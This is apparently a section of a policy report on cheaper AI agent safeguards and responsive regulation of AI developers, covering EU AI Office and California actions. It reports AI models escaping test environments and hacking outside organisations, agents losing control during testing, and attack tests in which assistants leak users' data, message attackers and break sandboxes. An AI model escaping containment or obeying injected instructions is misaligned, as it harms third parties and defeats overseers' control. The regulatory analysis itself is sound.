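No developer could write the last prompt, because it requires knowing the attacks beforehand. BaxBench uses it to estimate the most that a prompt could achieve. The general reminder, which anyone can write, produced about four fifths of the same gain. A company that makes coding agents could put the reminder in its standard prompt, and its customers would benefit without doing anything.

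Both methods still rely on instructions to the model. With the general reminder, about a third of the applications were either broken or insecure. Safe abstractions remain the stronger protection because they do not depend on the model following instructions.

### Cheaper proofs

Builders also depend on software libraries written by strangers, and have little way of knowing how safe these are. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof about what a program will do, and a computer checks every step. This can give much stronger assurance than testing, but until recently it took far too much work for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

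In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on vast numbers of generated inputs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

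No one needs to read all 180 million lines, which would be impossible. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, well-tested checking program will reject it and make the model try again. This makes proofs unusually safe to delegate to AI.

The proofs cover 239 test programs that pass data to the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input smaller than 64 MB. Testing could never establish this, because even a 100-byte input has about 10^241 possible values.

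The comparison with seL4 somewhat exaggerates the fall in cost, because seL4's proof covers everything the system is supposed to do, while the new proofs cover only certain kinds of failure. The new proofs also apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a chip design much less common than x86. Work on x86 has begun, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what two security companies believe is the first published proof of its kind for a complete x86 program under Linux.

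A proof also covers only the property someone chose to state. A library that never crashes could still return wrong answers or reveal private data. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that deciding what to prove becomes the hard part as proofs become easier to produce. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. The need to state the property is a serious obstacle for agents, since most of the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed never stated what safe behaviour was. A computer could check a specific rule such as "the agent never cancels a trip that has begun", but not a general one such as "the agent does nothing unsafe".

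Builders who use a verified library get the assurance with almost no extra effort. They install the corrected version like any other update and do not need to know that a proof exists.

### Dangers that remain

Even good safeguards can leave large gaps in an agent's defenses. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested 16 attacks on four open-source personal assistants, using recommended settings where possible. All 16 worked against OpenClaw. NemoClaw, a ready-made wrapper from Nvidia that runs OpenClaw in a container with a filtered network, stopped four of the five attacks aimed at breaking through the sandbox, but 11 of the 16 still succeeded. Seven attacks succeeded against each of the other two assistants, IronClaw and Nanobot, though some attacks did not apply to them.

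None of the four assistants could keep one user's conversations from another user. A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't help, because both users' data are inside it. The researchers think that giving each user or task a separate context would be feasible, but found no assistant that did so. All four would also send messages to outsiders on an attacker's behalf. A firewall that permits a messaging service lets through messages to a thief as well as to a colleague, so the agent would need a further check on whom it may contact.

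General-purpose agents have the fewest ready-made rules. Five benchmarks in Hong and colleagues' review had verifiable rules for the whole agent, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. An airline can list what its agent must never do, but the owner of a personal assistant that handles email, shopping and files would struggle to write such a list. A rule that suits one errand may also block the next.

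Harm can also pass through a channel that the user has approved. If hidden instructions lead a coding agent to write a subtly flawed repair, the sandbox will contain the agent, but the flaw will still enter the product when a reviewer approves the repair. Terok's developers admit that spotting such code is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent is trying to conceal it.

Finally, all of these tools rely on something else being trustworthy. Terok relies on a container that the agent can't escape and on the honesty of the company supplying the model. That company can read whatever the agent sends it and could send back harmful commands. Builders can reduce this dependence by running an open model on their own machines, but this adds expense and effort, and many of the most capable models are not available that way.

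## Responsive regulation: help first, penalties in reserve

Some developers will leave out a good safeguard even when it is ready to install. A regulator can respond with help or a penalty. Help alone is wasted on a company that has no intention of changing, and a penalty can turn a company that made an honest mistake into an opponent. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should start with help and choose the next step based on how the company responds.

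### The two pyramids

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's possible responses in an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because regulators use it most. Above it come a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and, at the narrow tip, its permanent loss. Braithwaite explains on his website that the lower steps are cheaper and less coercive, so regulators should normally try them first and move up only if they fail. Companies also need to know that the regulator can go further, because this gives them a reason to solve problems through persuasion.

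The middle steps make the threat believable. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a company will hardly ever use it, since closure is out of proportion to most offences and hurts workers and customers. Companies know this, so they can safely ignore the regulator's advice. If the regulator can also issue modest fines, it might really impose one next month.

Braithwaite and his colleagues later added a pyramid of supports, which builds on what companies already do well. It starts with education and praise and rises to prizes or grants. They hope leading companies will raise the standard of self-regulation and then help the laggards meet it. An AI regulator could, for example, pay a developer with an unusually good sandbox to publish it, and later expect other developers to match it.

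### Why persuasion needs a penalty behind it

The theory rests partly on a repeated game between a company and a regulator. Suppose that a safeguard costs a company $10,000 a year. The regulator can help, by giving advice, or be strict, with frequent inspections, legal demands and fines. The company's yearly costs might be:

| | Regulator helps | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses the safeguard | $10,000 | $25,000 |
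| Company leaves it out | $0 | $30,000 |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, cooperation fails. A company that expects help will leave the safeguard out and save $10,000. The regulator can foresee this, so it is strict from the start. The company then complies at a cost of $25,000, and the regulator has to pay for the inspections. Both would have been better off if the company had complied and the regulator had helped.

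They can reach that better result if they meet every year. Suppose the regulator helps any company that complied last year and is strict for one year with any that did not. Leaving out the safeguard saves $10,000 this year but adds $15,000 to next year's costs, so complying is cheaper. If the regulator never becomes strict, the company saves $10,000 every year by ignoring the regulator's advice, however good it is.

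The threat also has to be likely enough. If *q* is the chance that leaving out the safeguard leads to a strict year, the company complies only when

*q* × $15,000 > $10,000

so *q* must be above two thirds. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of violations but the regulator acts on only half of those. Then *q* is 40%, the expected cost of a violation is $6,000, and the company leaves the safeguard out. If the strict period lasted three years, the expected cost would rise to $18,000 and the company would comply.

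Mistaking honest companies for violators also weakens the incentive to comply. If 60% of violators face a strict year, but so do 30% of companies that complied, a violation raises a company's chance of a strict year by only 30 percentage points. The expected cost of a violation is then $4,500, which is again too little.

The calculation assumes that every company cares only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite thought many companies comply out of a sense of responsibility, which early punishment could destroy. Starting with help protects that sense of responsibility, and the harsher steps are for companies that lack it.

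### Tests on real regulators

Researchers have had difficulty finding regulators who behave as the theory recommends. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked Australian businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations. They distinguished between a "tit for tat" version of the theory, in which the agency responds to each of the company's moves in kind, and a "restorative justice" version, which relies on repairing the relationship.

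The study found little evidence that tit for tat was happening. Where it did happen, limited evidence linked it to better behaviour but not to better attitudes. The restorative version had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. The study relied on what companies said about the agency, and a company that has just been investigated may not judge the agency fairly.

Inspectors' own conduct may explain why the pattern is rare. In *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) observed and interviewed inspectors and carried out a survey. Inspectors chose different styles in comparable cases, and obstacles kept them from using the style that best suited a case. Businesses also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than they meant to be. In the game, both problems lead a violator and an honest company to expect more similar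 treatment from the regulator.

In *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, Earnhart and Glicksman (2015) found evidence for cooperation by surveying all the American chemical plants whose wastewater was regulated under the Clean Water Act between 1999 and 2001. They measured cooperation in seven ways, including whether the plant thought the regulator always treated it fairly, whether it usually dealt with the same official, and whether it would let inspectors in unannounced. Plants with more cooperative relationships managed their environmental duties better, as measured by how often they audited their own wastewater.

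The cooperation may not have caused the audits. A plant that checks itself often probably has fewer violations, which gives inspectors less reason to be harsh. Audits are also only an indirect measure of pollution, although earlier research linked more frequent audits to better compliance with discharge limits. Earnhart and Glicksman also cite contrary evidence from a Canadian study, which found that pulp and paper mills in Canada, where regulators mostly cooperated, complied with water pollution rules significantly less often than mills in the United States.

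### The lead-paint letters

A field experiment in California gives stronger evidence about cause because it randomly assigned the message each company received. Contractors who disturb old lead paint in homes need a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Applying is straightforward, but only about 3% of the California contractors likely to need a certificate had one. The EPA was inspecting fewer than 0.5% of renovators a year. Even if every inspection had led to the maximum penalty of $40,576 for a violation, a contractor without a certificate would have paid only about $200 a year on average.

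Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Sending a Message*, divided 25,000 uncertified contractors at random into five equal groups. In early 2023 the EPA sent four of the groups a letter. The plain version explained how to get certified and briefly mentioned penalties, and the other three added a short message to it. The table gives the share of contractors who obtained a certificate within four months:

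| Letter | All contractors | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Plain letter | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Threat: the EPA inspects uncertified firms first | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Moral appeal: lead harms children and adults | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Business appeal: Home Depot hires only certified firms | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

Overall, 4.8% of contractors who got the threatening letter obtained a certificate, compared with 4.0% of those who got the plain letter, a difference just short of statistical significance. That lead came entirely from contractors who had never held a certificate. The two letters did about equally well among contractors whose certificates had lapsed. Sending any letter at all made a much larger difference. Contractors who got the plain letter were about 18 times as likely to obtain a certificate as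 those who got no letter.

Short and colleagues conclude that a regulator can deter violations by making inspections seem more likely, without doing more of them. They suspect that many contractors had thought the EPA was unaware of them. They also warn that the effect may fade once contractors learn that inspections are still rare. The experiment did not measure whether certified contractors contained the dust. More than 95% of the contractors who received the threat remained uncertified, though some may not have needed a certificate.

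Inspections can reduce harm as well as paperwork violations. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency had inspected after choosing them at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Inspectors point out hazards and can also penalise employers for them, so the study cannot separate the effect of advice from that of punishment.

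### What could reconcile the results

Much of the conflict may come from what each study measured. A threat can prompt a plant to get a certificate, which is a single step that a regulator can check in a database. Monthly audits take continuing effort that inspectors rarely see, so they probably depend more on goodwill. Earnhart and Glicksman also cite a study of erosion and sediment rules, which found that cooperation improved compliance more for performance standards, which set a result, than for standards that prescribe a design.

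The companies also had different histories with their regulators. Chemical plants held permits, received inspections and knew they could be fined, so any cooperation took place under an existing threat of penalties. Most of the contractors had never dealt with the EPA's certification programme, and those that had responded no better to a threat than to a reminder. The lead-paint result is therefore weaker evidence against Ayres and Braithwaite's theory than it first appears, although it counts against their advice that regulators should not emphasise penalties at first contact.

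Mixing the two approaches seems to work better than choosing one. Braithwaite cites a 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues of research on corporate crime, which found that combinations of measures deterred offences more reliably than single ones. However, Short and colleagues mention a study of wastewater regulation in which coercive measures lost some of their effect as the regulator's general approach became more cooperative.

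The tone of an AI regulator's letter probably matters less than whether developers expect the regulator to notice them. Many safeguards need daily attention, such as keeping a list of permitted websites short. For these, help is likely to be a better choice than penalties once developers expect to be noticed.

### The steps for a small builder and a frontier company

Suppose a three-person company runs an agent that handles customers' bookings without a sandbox, while a frontier company, one that trains the most capable models, has agents that escaped from a test environment. The same ladder could look quite different for each:

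| Step | Small agent builder | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Help | A free sandbox template and someone to answer questions | Regular meetings about test results |
| Request for information | A one-page form about the agent's access | Detailed questions about containment and past incidents |
| Warning | A letter that names the missing safeguard and sets a deadline | A public warning and an outside evaluation of the model |
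| Order | Keep the agent away from customers' data until it has a sandbox | Fix the test environment before running more tests in it |
| Fine | A sum scaled to the company's income | A share of worldwide sales |
| Removal | A ban on offering the agent | Restriction or recall of the model |

In the cost inequality, the help at the bottom lowers *c*, and the penalties higher up raise *pL*. Most cases involving small builders should end at the first or second step. If a company skipped the sandbox only because of the setup work, a free template should be enough. A fine would achieve the same result with more work for everyone.

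The theory fits frontier companies less well. In the repeated game, a company can break the rules once before it is penalized. That is tolerable when the violation is a missing certificate, but an agent that can break into other companies' systems may do great harm the first time. Braithwaite describes starting at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid as a presumption, so a regulator could reasonably start higher, for example by testing a model before its release, when the first failure might be severe.

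Like closing a company, a recall would deprive many businesses of a tool they depend on, so a frontier company may doubt that any regulator would order one. The steps just below a recall, such as an order to fix one test environment, are therefore likely to influence companies more.

### What the regulator would need to see

To respond to a developer's conduct, the regulator has to know whether the safeguard is running, whether the agent has got past its limits, and whether the developer kept any earlier promises. If it relies on a form to find out, it may get a perfect record like the ones Ontario's hospitals produced for their surgical checklists.

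Small builders are hard to find. The EPA could write to 20,000 contractors because California licenses them and publishes their addresses, but there seems to be no similar register of people who build agents. A regulator could ask hosting companies and marketplaces to pass on its letters, then check the sandbox settings and logs of a random sample. Publicity can make a small number of checks a stronger deterrent. Short and colleagues cite research finding that press releases about workplace safety penalties strengthened deterrence even though the chance of inspection did not change.

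Frontier companies are few and easy to find, but they run their most dangerous tests in private. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

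A regulator that depends on such disclosures has to be careful about punishing them, and could waive some penalties for prompt reports, as the US aviation programme does. It can also penalise concealment more heavily than the incident itself, and open other reporting channels so that companies cannot count on keeping incidents secret. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, has started a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

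### The EU AI Office's first months

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, a set of escalating powers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these commitments binding.

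The companies' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision before enforcement began as "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so this is an industry view. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not yet in informal contact with the office. The document was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found it more complicated than the title suggested. Companies may have seen it as more threatening than the office intended, just as Dutch businesses saw their food inspectors as more threatening than the inspectors meant to be.

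Regulators spent longer trying to persuade OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had also disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

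The Commission may soon move from requests to formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from early December that the Commission was preparing these investigations and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

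So far the Commission has mostly escalated one step at a time. In September, however, a spokesperson publicly mentioned the power to recall models before the Commission had announced any formal step against either company. This reminded companies of the sanctions at the top of the pyramid, but it risked sounding like a threat the Commission wouldn't carry out.

A legal dispute could remove several steps. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers such research. If it does not, *q* falls close to zero for this kind of incident, and the companies would risk little by refusing to cooperate.

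Capacity is another limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. By early December, more than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the breach, long enough for a frontier company to replace the model involved. A penalty imposed after the company has released several new models will have less influence on how it tests them.

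### California's suit against OpenAI

California had fewer enforcement steps available. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face hack. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it. Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

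Bonta had earlier tried talking to OpenAI about a different subject, children's use of chatbots, and said in September 2025 that he was "encouraged" by a conversation with its chief executive, Sam Altman. After the hack, his office opened an investigation and issued subpoenas. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

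Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

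The civil penalty could be small. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalty for 80 incidents would be $200,000, a very small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might instead count violations by, for instance, the number of customers misled, and reach a far larger sum. In either case, the order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI.

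If the complaint is accurate, Bonta escalated only after OpenAI refused to cooperate, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. OpenAI disputes that account and describes its dealings with his office as constructive. Bonta could not use SB 53, so he had few options between a subpoena and a lawsuit. The case may make other companies less candid, since the complaint against OpenAI uses a figure the company supplied. But withholding information is also risky, because the complaint attacks OpenAI for what it allegedly withheld.

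It is too early to tell from either authority's record whether enforcement makes developers safer. OpenAI announced many of its improvements before the suit and before any formal EU investigation. The prospect of legal action may have encouraged them, but so may embarrassment or a wish to prevent another breach.

### Capture

Frequent friendly contact can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Officials may depend on a company for technical knowledge, hope to work there or want to avoid a quarrel. Responsive regulation gives them a lot of discretion over when to escalate, so they can excuse a company for years and call it persuasion. Outsiders may not notice, because capture can look much like patience. The risk is greater in AI because a handful of companies employ many of the people who understand the most capable models.

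Braithwaite takes the objection seriously and argues that regulation will be "captured and corrupted by money power" if only the state and business take part. He would bring in third parties, an arrangement he and Ayres called tripartism. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the right to take a company to court if the regulator will not. Companies could capture these groups too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

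The EU has adopted part of this idea. In November 2026, its AI Act Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, and one from a Portuguese AI company. The forum hears about the AI Office's enforcement work but can only advise. Other groups apply pressure from outside. Uuk describes an open letter from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. It urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market where needed. It also asked the EU to check companies' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about their own models.

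These groups have not seen the companies' replies to the Commission, so they cannot judge whether the companies deserve its patience. The Commission could publish each request, its deadline, and the reply with trade secrets and security details removed. Outsiders would then know when a company had missed a deadline and could ask why the Commission had not acted.

A weak regulator can also seek help from others with more power. Braithwaite calls this networked escalation, and developed it for poor countries, which struggle to escalate against powerful corporations alone. A small country that finds evidence of an unsafe agent could pass it to the EU, a state attorney general or the platform that hosts the agent, any of which may be able to impose a penalty that the small country cannot.

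## Legal rewards for taking the safe path

A regulator with a few dozen staff cannot visit every developer. The law can instead reward developers for taking the safe path by giving them a clearer idea of what it requires, fewer questions from officials or protection from some penalties. In the cost inequality, clearer rules lower *c* and the other rewards add to *b*. Governments now offer AI developers several such rewards, although some have not yet taken effect.

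### European standards and the code of practice

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants. Many of these duties are broad. The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity, and a small company may have to pay a lawyer to find out what that means. A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, lists specific steps for meeting such a duty. A developer who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the system as meeting the duties the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. For some biometric systems, following the standards also lets developers assess their own product instead of paying an approved outside body to do it.

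As of December 2026, this reward is still mostly unavailable. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the standards bodies were running late. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules. Developers preparing early have to work largely from draft standards.

The presumption of compliance can also protect a practice that isn't safe enough. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that many decisions about AI concern values, such as how much risk to people's welfare is acceptable in return for efficiency. Industry bodies that write technical standards don't answer to voters. If their standards are too weak, developers who meet them are still presumed to comply.

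General-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, have a code of practice instead. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The Commission promised signatories less administrative work, because it can mainly check whether they follow the code. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies another way and should expect more questions.

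OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, and the AI Office still sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after their models escaped from tests. Both companies may have hoped signing would protect them more, but if it ended all questions, it would most benefit a company that had no intention of following the code.

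### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a developer agrees a plan with a regulator, tests a product under supervision for a limited time and gets advice along the way. Under the AI Act, a developer who follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act during the trial. The developer must still compensate anyone the product harms. At the end, the developer receives a report that other authorities must take into account when they check the product. Small companies normally take part free of charge.

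Every EU country was supposed to have a sandbox by August 2026, but lawmakers postponed the deadline by a year. Texas's sandbox lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licences, in return for quarterly reports.

The best-known evidence comes from finance. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli and colleagues) found that British financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering the regulator's sandbox than similar companies outside it. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention. The study did not measure whether the companies' customers were any safer. Capacity is also limited because officials have to supervise each trial. The regulator can learn a lot from a national sandbox that takes 20 companies a year, but such a sandbox barely changes *c* for the thousands of developers outside it.

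### Safe harbours

Safe harbours can reach more people because developers don't have to apply for them. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of uses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the company cannot fix. A company is not liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, or if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for generative AI.

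The Texas rule gives companies a reason to look for problems. Without it, testing an agent may do nothing for a company except produce evidence against it. But the reward is small. Most of the bans apply only if the developer intended the harm, so a careless developer has little to fear from this law even without the safe harbour. The safe harbour also doesn't stop customers from suing under other laws.

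The NIST framework mostly describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage its risks, so two companies could both follow it even if one runs its agents in a sandbox and the other gives them full access. A court would have to decide what "substantially complies" means. Companies may respond by producing documents, much as Ontario's hospitals ticked their checklists.

A broader safe harbour would also discourage developers from doing more than the recognised framework requires. Suppose a leak would do $200,000 of harm, the developer is liable for all of it, and an extra safeguard would cut the chance of a leak by half a percentage point. The safeguard would reduce the developer's expected liability by $1,000, so it would be worth buying for $300. But if the developer can't be sued because it already follows the framework, it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Lawmakers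 can reduce this problem by limiting the protection, for example to punitive damages, so that the developer still pays for the harm itself.

Several American states offer companies legal protection for good cybersecurity. Since 2018, an Ohio company that suffers a data breach can defend itself against some lawsuits by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law is more limited and protects companies only from punitive damages. Texas adopted the same limited protection in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

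No one seems to have soundly measured whether any of these laws led more companies to adopt a framework or reduced breaches. This would be hard to measure because large companies operate in many states, and a company with better security may also detect more breaches. A rough calculation suggests the effects are modest. If a security programme costs $40,000 a year and a company has a 2% annual chance of a breach that leads to $500,000 in legal costs and damages, even a legal defence that eliminated all of those losses would be worth only $10,000 a year. That would be enough to persuade only companies that were already close to adopting the programme. The real value is lower because the company has to prove its compliance in court.

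Delaying a law can also remove the reward for preparing early. Colorado passed an AI law in May 2024 that requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, through risk programmes and impact assessments. As of March 2026, its provisions would not apply until June at the earliest (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). A company that built a risk programme straight away went two years without a legal reward for it, and will probably wait next time.

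### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, relies more on duties than rewards. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue over $500 million and train models using more than a set amount of computing. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

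In return, companies get to write their own safety rules. They can remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the state exempts their incident reports from public records requests. If the state decides that a federal reporting rule is equivalent, a company can follow that rule instead of filing twice.

SB 53 is a reduced version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what lawmakers left out, including a requirement that companies be able to shut their models down completely. Lawmakers also dropped a provision letting the attorney general update the rules. Instead, a state department recommends changes to the legislature.

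Supporters see California's SB 53 as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that regulating early may lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies choose their safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that California still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be and needs stronger ways to evaluate their claims.

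Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no binding standards. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework but not for having a weak one, which can discourage ambitious promises. A company that promises six weeks of testing for every model breaks the law if it once manages only five. A careful lawyer would therefore recommend promising "appropriate testing", because a company that did so and spent two weeks on it probably wouldn't be breaking the law.

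New York and Illinois have nevertheless copied the approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that both states have enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's takes effect in January 2027. The paper argues that transparency is the right starting point while the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Rewards without inspection

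The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known test of whether companies keep safety promises that nobody checks. The American industry's trade association started it after the Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes covering areas such as pollution, accident prevention and transport, and could advertise that promise. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members who ignored the codes.

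*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, they reduced their pollution more slowly than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

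Members' plants might have been harder to clean up, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used statistical methods meant to correct for which companies chose to join, and still found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds.

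The cost inequality may explain this difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so much of the total harm, *H*, is also the company's loss, *L*. The neighbours bear most of the harm from legal pollution. Companies may therefore have used the programme's advice where it saved them money and ignored it elsewhere. By the same logic, an AI company that signs a voluntary code should protect its models from theft more reliably than it protects strangers from its agents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups similarly complained in a letter to the Senate that AI companies' voluntary transparency commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

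Inspection can make such promises more reliable. The EPA lets companies avoid most or all of the punitive part of a fine if they look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied this reward by following industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones improved.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. One possible explanation is that frequent inspections remind willing managers to keep their promises, while threats draw promises from companies that only want the threat to go away. Plants with a poor record of compliance were much less likely to follow through.

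Inspections in the study were not random, so regulators may have watched the plants that were easier to improve. But if its findings are correct, rewards mostly help companies that already comply fairly well. An AI regulator that waived penalties for developers who promptly reported their violations would still have to inspect them, and the waiver probably wouldn't reform the worst ones.

### Buying oversight from private regulators

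Governments may lack the skills to inspect AI companies. Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose creating a market for those skills. They have been developing the idea since 2019.

The government first decides what result it wants, which could be a number, such as the highest acceptable rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators then apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve the result. Each company covered by the law must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one. The private regulator writes detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalises those that break them. The government audits the regulators.

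Hadfield and Clark expect competition between private regulators to produce better regulatory technology. A private regulator of banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. A private regulator of AI agents might supply clients with a hardened sandbox that reports its own settings. Installing the sandbox would satisfy most of the rules, and a regulator whose sandbox broke fewer builds would win more clients. Few government inspectors have such a direct reason to make compliance easier. A private regulator with licences in several countries could also save its clients from dealing with each government separately.

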